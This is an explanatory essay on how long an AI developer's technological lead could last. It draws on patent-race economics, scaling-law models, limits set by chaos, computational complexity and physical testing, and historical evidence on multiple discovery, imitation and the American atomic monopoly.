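In several early models of patent races, a firm's past research had no effect on its present chance of success, so nobody could get ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied what happens when experience counts. They considered two firms that both expect to lose money if they keep racing until one makes the discovery. If the firms have the same research technology and work at a fixed pace, even a tiny head start is decisive. The firm that starts first will be the first to reach the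 point where carrying on is worthwhile, and it will stay in the race from then on, so its rival would lose money by staying too. The rival foresees this and drops out at the start, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it might overtake the leader. This can happen when research takes place in stages, because the firm with less experience may still make the preliminary breakthrough first and force the other out. It can also happen when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because the follower can catch up before the leader responds. As that delay shrinks to zero, a tiny head start is again enough to decide the race. In both cases, firms that are nearly level compete hard, but once one gets far enough ahead, the others give up.

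No developer has to drop out if market revenue can cover everyone's research costs. A developer that expected never to lead could stay in business if second place were profitable.

In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) asked whether the leader or the laggard works harder as a long race between two firms goes on. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined payoff. Suppose each firm earns 40 when they are level, but a firm two steps ahead earns 100 and its rival earns nothing. If the leader is one step ahead, the next step is worth 60 to the leader (100 instead of 40) and 40 to the laggard, so the leader has more to gain and will probably pull away. If instead each earns 60 when level, and they earn 90 and 20 when two steps apart, the next step is worth 30 to the leader and 40 to the laggard, so the laggard has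 the stronger motive.

In simulations, Budd and colleagues found that the cost of effort can make the laggard work harder than the leader, even when every other effect favours the leader.

In AI, developers' profits and a laggard's incentive to catch up depend heavily on how customers choose between equally good models. If customers buy the cheaper one, prices fall towards the cost of running the models, and combined profits are highest when one developer is far ahead. If customers want several suppliers, or prefer different models for different work, evenly matched developers can all earn good profits, and the laggard has more reason to catch up.

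A leader may also pull away from a rival that spends the same amount on research. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with fixed research budgets that choose between two lines of research. If both choose the same line, they succeed or fail together, and the laggard never catches up. The laggard therefore tends to choose a different line from the leader, even a slightly less promising one, and falls further behind on average. If one line is much better, both firms take it. Cabral warns that the result depends heavily on having only two firms. He compares it to sailing, where a leading boat can shadow a single rival but has a much harder choice against a fleet. AI has several leading developers, so the model is a weak guide to competition among them.

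Models of patent races also assume that the winner can exclude everyone else. AI developers rely heavily on secrecy, which can't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently. Gilbert explains that when rights aren't exclusive, large firms may have more reason to innovate, because they can apply a cheaper process to more of their own output. A method that cut the cost of producing each answer by 10% would save the most money for the developer with the most usage. Gilbert found modest empirical support for this advantage in improvements to production processes. For new products, he found little evidence that monopoly or high concentration promotes innovation, and some evidence that competition does.

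AI could also shorten the time a successful innovator keeps its advantage. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), firms can enter research freely and all have access to AI. AI makes ambitious combinations of ideas easier for each firm, but it also speeds up competitors, so a new monopoly ends sooner. Under some conditions, firms respond to high levels of automation by attempting smaller advances. A leader that kept its best research AI to itself would avoid much of this competitive pressure.

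The staged race with hidden progress, combined with Reinganum's uncertainty about success, fits AI research best. Researchers don't know in advance which ideas will work, and developers can hide unreleased models. But these races end with a single prize, while AI developers keep releasing new models and learning from each other's. If AI contributed strongly to AI research, experience would also count for more, which would make it harder for a trailing developer to overtake the leader.

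Gilbert and Newbery's assumption that more money reliably wins fits one part of AI development better, because developers can predict fairly well how adding compute will improve a model's training results.

### Why extra compute brings less and less

The prediction comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates compute to loss. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so lower is better. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, used this version:

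loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Ten times as much compute cuts the part of the loss above 1.7 by 30%, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains of that part by another 30%. Each tenfold increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the last and reduces the loss by less.

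Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on training. Both start with that budget, which under the paper's assumptions was enough to train a leading model in about 2017. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year without any extra spending. The leader also multiplies its budget by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold.

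With a starting budget of $1,000 buying 10^20 operations, these parameters give the following results:

| Year | Leader's budget | Meek loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 1.2 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
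| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |

The difference peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and then shrinks. By year ten the leader spends 336,000 times as much as the meek developer but is so close to the floor that it has little left to gain. The meek developer is still improving noticeably. An older version of the scaling law, with an exponent of 0.057, delays the peak to about ten years.

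Much of the meek developer's progress comes from spillovers, because the model assumes it gets every improvement in algorithms immediately and for free. If it benefited only from better hardware, the difference would peak at about 0.55 after nearly six years and still be 0.49 after ten. The gap would eventually close, but a follower might not be able to wait that long.

Gundlach and colleagues found only sparse data to compare with their model. Among AI models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best had been catching up with the best models at any price on a difficult knowledge test. But when they used a model's size as a rough proxy for its training compute, the gap seemed constant or even growing. Falling prices also help customers more directly than they help competitors, because a cheap model that performs almost as well as an expensive one may come from the same developer.

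### Whether a small difference in loss matters

One objection is that people don't want low loss for its own sake. Two models could predict ordinary text almost equally well, yet only one might be able to find the error in a long proof.

Gundlach and colleagues reply that lower loss generally goes with better performance on tests of knowledge. Scores on these tests rise slowly, then quickly, then level off near a maximum. The gap in scores between the leader and its rivals therefore widens and then narrows, much as the gap in loss does. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer but still disappears.

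They also estimate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives an average of about 13 tokens when the difference in loss is at its peak and 30 tokens after ten years. The models become harder to tell apart, but 30 tokens is still only a sentence or two. A human judge would need far more text, though that doesn't show that the difference is unimportant.

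Gundlach and colleagues concede much of the objection. A few tokens of arithmetic hardly affect average loss, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them. In a contest, an opponent can look for the situations that a weaker system handles badly. The researchers are also unsure whether their argument holds for systems that learn from self-generated data, which may teach skills that ordinary human text doesn't.

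### Measures that close and measures that widen

All three returned to the problem in July 2026, with two others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same two developers can converge on one measure of a capability and move apart on another.

Suppose both developers' effective compute grows exponentially, but the leader's grows faster. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the difference between the developers' scores approaches zero over time, and "mighty" if it does not. Any measure with a maximum is meek, provided that extra compute never lowers the score, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, given some conditions on how smoothly it grows. A score that rises by one point for every tenfold increase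 in compute is mighty, because the leader's compute increases tenfold more often than its rival's.

To explain why useful measures can behave so differently, they start with a task that has many steps, all of which have to go right. A system that makes an error in 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, while one that makes an error in 0.1% of steps has an even chance of completing 693. A difference of less than one percentage point in accuracy on each step therefore leads to a tenfold difference in the length of task the systems can handle. However, under the scaling law they use, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

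The same capability can therefore appear in both columns:

| Capability | Gap eventually closes | Gap keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Loss | Logarithm of the loss above the floor |
| Answering questions | Percentage correct | Number of nines of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) |
| Completing long tasks | Success rate on tasks of a fixed length | Length of task completed half the time |
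| Playing games | Win rate against a fixed opponent | Strength rating with no upper limit |

The right-hand column assumes that the observed trends with training compute continue. Extra compute used while a system is answering or playing can have more limited effects. In some board games, for example, Elo ratings level off as players use more compute during a game.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with METR's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In their example, both developers start level in March 2023. The leader's horizon then doubles every seven months, and the follower moves along the same path at about 55% of the speed. After five years, the leader's horizon is 37 hours and the follower's is 2.6 hours, and their success rates on one-hour tasks are 96% and 69%. After ten years, the horizons are about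 14,000 hours and 67 hours, but the success rates on one-hour tasks are closer, at 99.97% and 97%. Fogelson and colleagues present these curves as stylized estimates, not forecasts.

A customer who only needs one-hour tasks done would eventually have little reason to pay more for the leader's system, but a customer with a project lasting months might find the follower's system useless. Chess has already reached this point for people who want an unbeatable opponent. A cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so they gain nothing from a stronger program, although someone entering a tournament between programs still would.

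In a tournament, rewards depend on rank, as they do when a government contract goes to whichever model scores highest. The leader could win every such contract even if its advantage had almost disappeared, so a limit on how high models can score would not protect the follower. In practice, luck in the results would give a close follower some chance of winning.

Convergence can also take a long time when the leader keeps its improvements secret. On a meek measure, Fogelson and colleagues expect convergence eventually as long as some progress is shared, but the gap usually grows before it shrinks. A newcomer has to repay its investors during that period. On mighty measures, they think spending on compute gives the leader a lasting advantage, but only while customers pay enough for the extra capability to fund that spending. If revenue stopped growing fast enough, the gap in compute could begin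 to shrink.

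## How far complexity limits a faster thinker

A leader's AI may be far better than a follower's at predicting text or writing code, but how much that helps depends on the problem. People who doubt that a faster thinker would leave everyone behind often say that the world is too complex. They may mean that small errors in measuring a chaotic system soon ruin a forecast, that some calculations have no known shortcut, that many useful facts about places, people and markets are known only locally, so somebody has to gather them, or that physical trials take time.

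### Chaos and the price of a longer forecast

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even an unlimited intelligence would be bad at some tasks. Their main examples are chaotic systems, in which uncertainty grows exponentially over time. They write that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical records for the same place. More intelligence can't remove the problem, because every instrument has limited precision and events at the scale of atoms add further uncertainty.

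Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the error in the starting measurements then keeps the forecast useful for two more days. A millionfold improvement is about 20 halvings, so it buys about 40 days, and the next 40 days would take another millionfold improvement. In general:

extra days = doubling time × log₂(improvement in measurement)

How far ahead a forecaster can predict grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. A leader that measured the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately than its follower would forecast the weather only about 20 days further ahead.

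AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* applies the same reasoning to pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk. Knowing the starting position a thousand times more precisely, if physics allowed it, would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

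For weather, even 40 days is probably an overestimate. On the standard view, very small errors grow faster than larger ones, so each halving of the error adds less time than the one before. If the first halving added two days and each later one added 80% as much as the last, a millionfold improvement would add just under ten days, and no improvement could add more than ten.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the usual estimate that weather can be predicted only about two weeks ahead. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with a reconstruction of the real weather, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and tried again. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In 61 cases, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the starting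 state to 32 days of weather, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting states required knowing the weather that followed. The results also apply only to large weather patterns, since the version of GraphCast Vonich and Hakim used doesn't represent small ones. Errors doubled in about a day at first and later every 5.8 days, though Vonich and Hakim warn against treating the slower rate as a property of the atmosphere. A millionfold reduction in the initial error would extend the forecast by 20 days if errors always doubled daily, or by 116 days if they always doubled every 5.8 days.

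The adjusted starting states may also have compensated for mistakes in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast instead. The improvement was similar, so a better forecast doesn't prove that the starting state was closer to the truth. They then accepted changes to the starting state only if both models' forecasts improved. The gap between the two models' gains shrank from 64% to 10%, which suggests that at least some of the corrections were real.

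AI models may also make the weather look more predictable than it is. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on forecasts from one day in June 2021. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, but the models had difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of the smallest errors. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. In a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, AI trained on every variable reproduced something like the missing growth, but its forecasts of the large-scale variables were about seven times worse.

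They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather. A version that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. One that moves an hour at a time showed more realistic error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, so it has more chances to add its own errors. Still, both experiments suggest that a forecaster can do better by ignoring detail it doesn't need. Vonich and Hakim go further and conclude that small errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, so those patterns could be predictable for a month.

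Whichever view is right, rivals seem able to compete in this part of forecasting. University researchers did this work with published models and public weather records, and each of Vonich and Hakim's adjusted starting states took about four hours to compute on a single chip. A leader with much better AI might extend useful forecasts by days or weeks, but rivals could already get close to the present limit.

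### Calculations with no known shortcut

A leader also gains little from extra computing power when the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For example, a delivery company may want the shortest round trip through a list of towns. With ten towns there are 181,440 possible routes, and with 20 there are about 61 million billion. Some methods avoid checking them all, but no known method finds the best route quickly for every map. If a method's work doubles with each extra town, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more towns in the same time.

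The technology writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue against an intelligence explosion. He said that if designing a better mind gets steeply harder as the mind improves, self-improvement will slow down rather than accelerate. The essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this argument confuses the difficulty of a general problem with the difficulty of getting a useful result.

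Gwern points out that people rarely need a perfect answer to the hardest version of a problem. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. They had also found exact solutions to problems with as many as 85,900 cities. Sometimes it is easier to change the problem, such as by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that is bad at finding its way.

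A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity No Bar to AI* thinks Gwern goes too far in discounting complexity theory. The theory correctly suggests that sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, and it is a better guide when it covers average cases and approximate answers. So a problem's difficulty is still some evidence that progress will be slow, but the evidence is weak if nobody has looked hard for an approximation.

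Good approximations can help a follower or leave it further behind. If both developers can plan routes within 0.05% of the best possible, the leader can save almost nothing by planning better. But Gwern notes that shipping companies keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit, so saving the last 1% or 2% of their costs could be a major advantage. And if only the leader knows the approximation, the follower still has to solve the original problem.

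Protein folding shows how much a shortcut can matter. Naam gave some cases of folding as examples of exponential difficulty. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and a typical chain has far too many possible shapes for a computer to try them all. The AI system AlphaFold instead learned from data which shapes to expect. Manyika (2026) recounts in *Introductory Notes* that the team released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and that over 3.3 million scientists have used them. If the team had kept its method and results secret, rivals would have had to find the shortcut themselves.

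### Facts that someone has to gather

A shopkeeper knows which customers pay late, and a technician knows which machine jams in damp weather. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about the problem of using such scattered knowledge. A distant thinker can't work out these facts from general principles. Some don't exist until somebody acts. For example, a company may have to offer a new product to learn what people will pay for it.

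AI can gather information much faster, because copies of one system can interview thousands of people or monitor thousands of machines at once. But it still needs permission from the machines' owners, and people may lie or refuse to answer.

AI can also learn more from limited data than experts expect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records, but today's AI models do it with about 40. Older methods looked for a past day that closely matched the present one, while neural networks learn general patterns and can apply what they learn in one region to another. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that no change to a model's design can make up for information missing from its training data.

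Who benefits depends on who has the data. Followers can train on the same public weather records as the leader. Records of how customers use a product usually stay with the company that sells it, so a leader with more customers learns more, as in Sytsma's model of two economies. A hospital group or a manufacturer may have records that the leader lacks, and it can share them with one of the leader's rivals. A follower with fewer customers and no special sources of data gets no such help.

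### When thinking is only part of the work

The writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". On his site, The Technium, he argues that no AI could work out how the human body ages just by reading all the scientific literature, or get from past nuclear experiments to working fusion in a day. It would have to run experiments, build prototypes and learn from failures. Kelly still expects AI to speed up discovery, but he thinks the physical world will often limit how fast it can go.

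This limit helps a follower more when more of the work is testing. Suppose a discovery takes 100 months at the old pace: 70 months of thinking and 30 months of physical tests that nobody can speed up. A leader that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in about two days and the whole project in just over 30 months. A follower that thinks ten times faster needs seven months for the thinking and 37 months in all.

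The general formula is:

overall speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on testing, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. If p is 0.3 and the leader thinks 100 times faster than the follower, the leader works at 3.33 times the old pace and the follower at 2.70 times. The leader therefore makes discoveries 23% faster than the follower.

The result is very sensitive to p. If testing takes 60% of the original time, the leader's advantage falls to about 7%. If testing takes 10%, the advantage is 88%, and at 1% the leader makes discoveries almost ten times as fast as the follower. One figure can't describe both mathematics, which needs few physical tests, and drug development, which needs many.

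A 23% advantage can also grow into a long lead. If both developers start level and keep up these speeds for ten years, the leader will have made 33 years of progress at the old pace and the follower 27. The follower will then need another 2.3 years to get to where the leader is, and this lag will keep growing.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive. By the formula above, even infinitely fast thinking can't speed up a project tenfold if physical testing takes more than 10% of the original time. In such fields, a century of progress in a decade would require shorter or fewer tests.

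### Fewer tests, and tests side by side

Better thinking can reduce the number of tests needed. If one design in 1,000 works, a laboratory has to test 1,000 on average to find a success, but only ten if AI raises the success rate to one in ten. Manyika reports that in protein design, AI raised by orders of magnitude the share of designs that bind to their target.

Computation can also replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods, at their present rate, would have taken 80 years to do what AlphaFold did in one. They add that AlphaFold mostly predicts a protein's final shape, and that experiments can reveal other properties that matter for drugs. Manyika, who leads AI research teams, warns that some announced breakthroughs in computer simulations haven't matched reality.

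The table below shows the same 100-month project with different amounts of time spent on testing. The leader still thinks 1,000 times faster than people, and the follower ten times faster.

| Leader's testing | Follower's testing | Leader finishes in | Follower finishes in | Leader's speed relative to follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 30 months | 30.1 months | 37 months | 1.23 |
| 15 months | 15 months | 15.1 months | 22 months | 1.46 |
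| 3 months | 3 months | 3.1 months | 10 months | 3.26 |
| 3 months | 30 months | 3.1 months | 37 months | 12.1 |
| 30 months | 3 months | 30.1 months | 10 months | 0.33 |

If both cut their testing equally, the follower still finishes about seven months after the leader, but the leader's relative speed increases because thinking makes up more of the remaining work. If only the leader needs fewer tests, it works 12 times as fast as the follower. This could easily happen if better thinking reduces testing by producing better designs.

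The last row shows the opposite case, where a follower with much faster testing finishes first even though it thinks a hundred times more slowly. A company with better laboratories or a country with more factories might be in this position. A leader in AI could respond by buying or renting similar facilities, but if none were available, it would need time to build them.

Robots can shorten testing by running tests side by side, as long as one test doesn't depend on the result of another. Suppose the 30 months consist of ten tests lasting three months each. With enough robots to run them all at once, testing takes three months, as in the third row. If five of the tests must follow one another and the other five can run together, testing takes 18 months. The leader is then 38% faster than a follower with the same robots and about twice as fast as a follower without robots.

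Adding robots cannot shorten a test that has to last five years, such as a trial of whether a drug prevents a slow-developing disease. Some delays, though, come from institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in 2020 an American regulator held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced. A government could shorten such a delay, perhaps for its own developers but not for foreign rivals.

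Experts disagree about how far AI could get without new experiments. According to Manyika, Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, believes that larger versions of current AI designs will eventually learn cause and effect in biology if they have enough data. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks AI could help biologists predict results and rely less on trial and error. Fei-Fei Li, another computer scientist, thinks AI will need models of the three-dimensional world and a body to act in it. If Amodei is right, testing will take up a smaller share of biological research, which would favour the best thinker. But someone would still have to collect the data, much of it from experiments.

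### Doing better than a rival

Gwern's broader answer to arguments from complexity is that a system only needs to be better than its rivals, not perfect. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an extra 1% a year on investments can make a fortune. Small advantages also add up when contests repeat. In 2016, the chess program Komodo's rating implied that it would win about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his best. If no games were drawn, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

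The same reasoning applies to discovery. If successes come at random and the leader's come 23% more often, the leader will make a given discovery first about 55% of the time, but it has about an 85% chance of winning most of 101 such races. A follower that wins 45 of them could run a very good business if each discovery earned money separately, but might earn nothing if customers bought only from the overall winner.

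Gwern also argues that an agent can steer a process that it can't predict. If the forecast's error doubles every two days, someone who plans 40 days ahead and never measures again needs a starting error about a million times smaller than the final error they can tolerate. Someone who measures again and corrects course every two days needs each measurement's error to be only half the error they can tolerate. The pinball analysis and much of the argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concern prediction, so they apply less to an agent that can keep intervening.

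*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) upright, even though its swing can be chaotic. A LessWrong commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* says that the better an agent can control outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. Another commenter, discussing *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, suggests that a capable AI would choose plans that don't require it to predict unpredictable events.

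An agent can steer a system only if it notices errors in time and can do something about them. A weather forecaster, for example, can't push a storm aside. Steering a factory or a laboratory takes sensors, machinery and permission to use them, and an established rival may have more of all three. If a thinker is already fast enough to correct a machine before anything goes wrong, being a thousand times faster won't help it steer that machine.

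*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* also objects that if unpredictability made planning useless, people couldn't have achieved what they have. A superintelligence would gain little only if people had already found most of the useful patterns in the world, and the post argues that there is no good reason to assume this. But it doesn't show that many important patterns remain in any particular field, so claims about how much a superintelligence would gain there need evidence from that field.

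### Whether the follower meets the same limit

A limit on the leader helps a follower only if the follower can get close to it. AI Impacts makes this point about people and AI. If people, perhaps with the help of specialised AI, are already near the highest possible level of a skill, a superintelligence can't be much better at it. If they are far below that level, they may be at a serious disadvantage even though the superintelligence can't improve any further. For example, even a perfect player can't beat a careful one at noughts and crosses, but a perfect chess player would beat a beginner.

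Limits can also help some followers and not others. The need for long clinical trials helps a drug company that can afford to run them, but a start-up with equally good ideas may run out of money before the first trial ends. In AI research, the need for compute can have the same effect. The limits that stop established firms from getting far ahead of each other may therefore also make it harder for newcomers to enter the field.

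Complexity also affects how easily followers can copy the leader. When the hard part is finding the answer, copying may be easy. If only one design in 1,000 works, the leader tests about 1,000, but a follower that learns which one worked may need to test only that one. The follower saves more time and money when the leader's search is slower and more expensive.

Copying is much harder when many parts all have to be right. Suppose a manufacturing process has 20 settings and a follower has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The follower's chance of getting them all right is only 12%, and with 100 settings it is about one in 37,000. The follower can find its mistakes by running tests, but those take time, just as the leader's did. States that try to copy complex weapons face a similar problem.

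Hanson argues that no project can get far ahead if ability is made up of many small pieces. Nobody is likely to find all the pieces first, but once a leader has put enough of them together, a follower that learns only some of them may gain very little.

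## How long technological leads have lasted

Sociologists and economists have gathered evidence on how often others rediscover what a leader knows and how quickly rivals copy it. Military history also has cases where governments tried very hard to keep a lead or end one.

### Discoveries made more than once

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions with more than one independent inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901 (Kelly, 2010). Five people had claims to the steamboat, and at least six to the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas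 concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports that the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases of multiple discovery, where people independently discover the same thing, by 1961. Merton argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones made only once need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes one piece of evidence: many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and other scientists made them again.

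Lists like these can't show how common multiple discovery is, because their compilers didn't set out to survey all discoveries, including those made only once (Clancy, *How common is independent discovery?*). Merton (1963) noted in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many people tried and failed. So nobody can say how many people have to work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. Merton warned that if funders avoided duplication by paying very few teams to work on each problem, some discoveries might not come for a long time. The same could happen if only two or three AI developers could afford a certain kind of experiment.

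Potter wanted a sample that included inventions with a single inventor, so he took about 190 inventions dated 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions and looked up the history of each. In 105 cases, somebody else had described a workable version or made a serious attempt to build one. In 72, more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did. He tried to leave out copies, such as Thomas Hancock's vulcanization process, which Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more independent teams invented almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time, which is a stronger claim than Potter's count supports.

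For ordinary research, the rates that Clancy collected are much lower:

| Sample | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Historic inventions, 1800–1970 (Potter) | 38%, or 55% including failed attempts and descriptions |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably an overestimate |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Scientists' current projects, 1966 | About 2.5% |
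| American patents, 1998–2014 | 0.02% |

The protein figure is probably the most reliable. Before biologists publish the structure of a protein, they usually submit it in confidence to a shared database. These records show when two teams were working on the same structure, so Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. The figure for 1966 comes from Warren Hagstrom's survey of 1,947 academics. Of these, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on, and Clancy doubles this because a typical project was probably half finished.

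The importance of a problem explains much of the difference between the top of the table and the rest, because more teams work on a problem when they can see that the answer will matter. Hill and Stein found that papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins.

Clancy also estimates how long it would take somebody else to make a discovery if the first discoverer had never published it. If the chance of rediscovery is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody will have made the discovery after 20 years is above 50%. At 10% a year, which he thinks plausible for an important idea, that chance falls to 12%. Even at that rate, it takes more than six years for rediscovery to become more likely than not, so a follower that relied on rediscovery alone could end up far behind.

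When conflict has cut scientists off from each other, their research has diverged. During the First World War, scientists on each side cited the other side's papers 85% less than before, and the subjects of their papers moved further apart every year. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. In 1990, the mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had recently asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

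This evidence weakens part of Hanson's case, because the small advances he expects in AI are the kind that others are least likely to rediscover. If a leader kept thousands of them secret, its followers would rediscover only a few. But the followers might not need the same advances. American mathematicians did well without much of what Soviet mathematicians knew, because they had strengths of their own.

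### How quickly companies learned from each other

In 1981, the economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, published data they had gathered by asking companies about the cost and time of copying 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, a legal copy cost about 65% as much as the original had cost to develop and took about 70% as long. In about one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Patents didn't stop imitation for long, since rivals copied about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

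Mansfield published a second study in 1985, using data from 100 American companies. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year. They spread through employees who changed jobs, through suppliers and customers, and through patent applications.

Together, the averages give a rough estimate of the typical lag. If a product took three years to develop and its details leaked a year after it was finished, a rival that needed 70% of the original development time to copy it would finish 3.1 years after the leader. A leader that released a new generation every three years would therefore stay about one generation ahead, even though rivals copied everything it made.

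These were mostly ordinary commercial products that a rival could buy and take apart. A developer that uses its best AI only inside the company gives its rivals less to examine. Individual cases also varied widely around the averages. In about half of the 1981 cases, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of the original development cost.

Governments have also tried to stop industrial knowledge from spreading abroad. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789. He was soon building spinning machines from memory in Rhode Island, about 20 years after Richard Arkwright had patented the design in England. Sytsma cites Britain's machinery and America's semiconductors as commanding leads that eroded, and says such leads always have. But Britain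 remained the leading industrial power for decades after Slater's mill opened. Its rivals needed more than the knowledge of how to build the machines, and they took much longer to match its factories, skilled workforce and trade.

### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its own about four years later, in August 1949. Mateusz, who wrote about AI races for the research group Convergence Analysis, presents the Soviet arsenal as a response to the American one. Hiroshima did make the bomb a much higher priority for Stalin, but the Soviet project had begun earlier in the war.

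Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb, passed details of its design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was close to a copy. The Soviet Union still took four years to turn the design into a weapon, because it had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium.

In a comment on KatjaGrace's reading guide, JoshuaFox suggests that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities during this period and quickly building more bombs. Lumifer replies that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, army and factories in 1941 and 1942. Lumifer adds that it had a good air force and air defences in 1945, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

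The size of the American stockpile supports Lumifer's view. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, 13 at the end of 1947 and about 50 at the end of 1948. In June 1948, while the United States was still the only country with the bomb, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The Americans and their allies supplied the city by air for almost a year, and neither side went to war over it.

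The American nuclear monopoly might have become more dangerous if it had lasted longer. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons. If the Soviet Union had still had no bomb then, American leaders could have threatened far more damage with much less fear of retaliation, though the Soviet army would still have been in central Europe.

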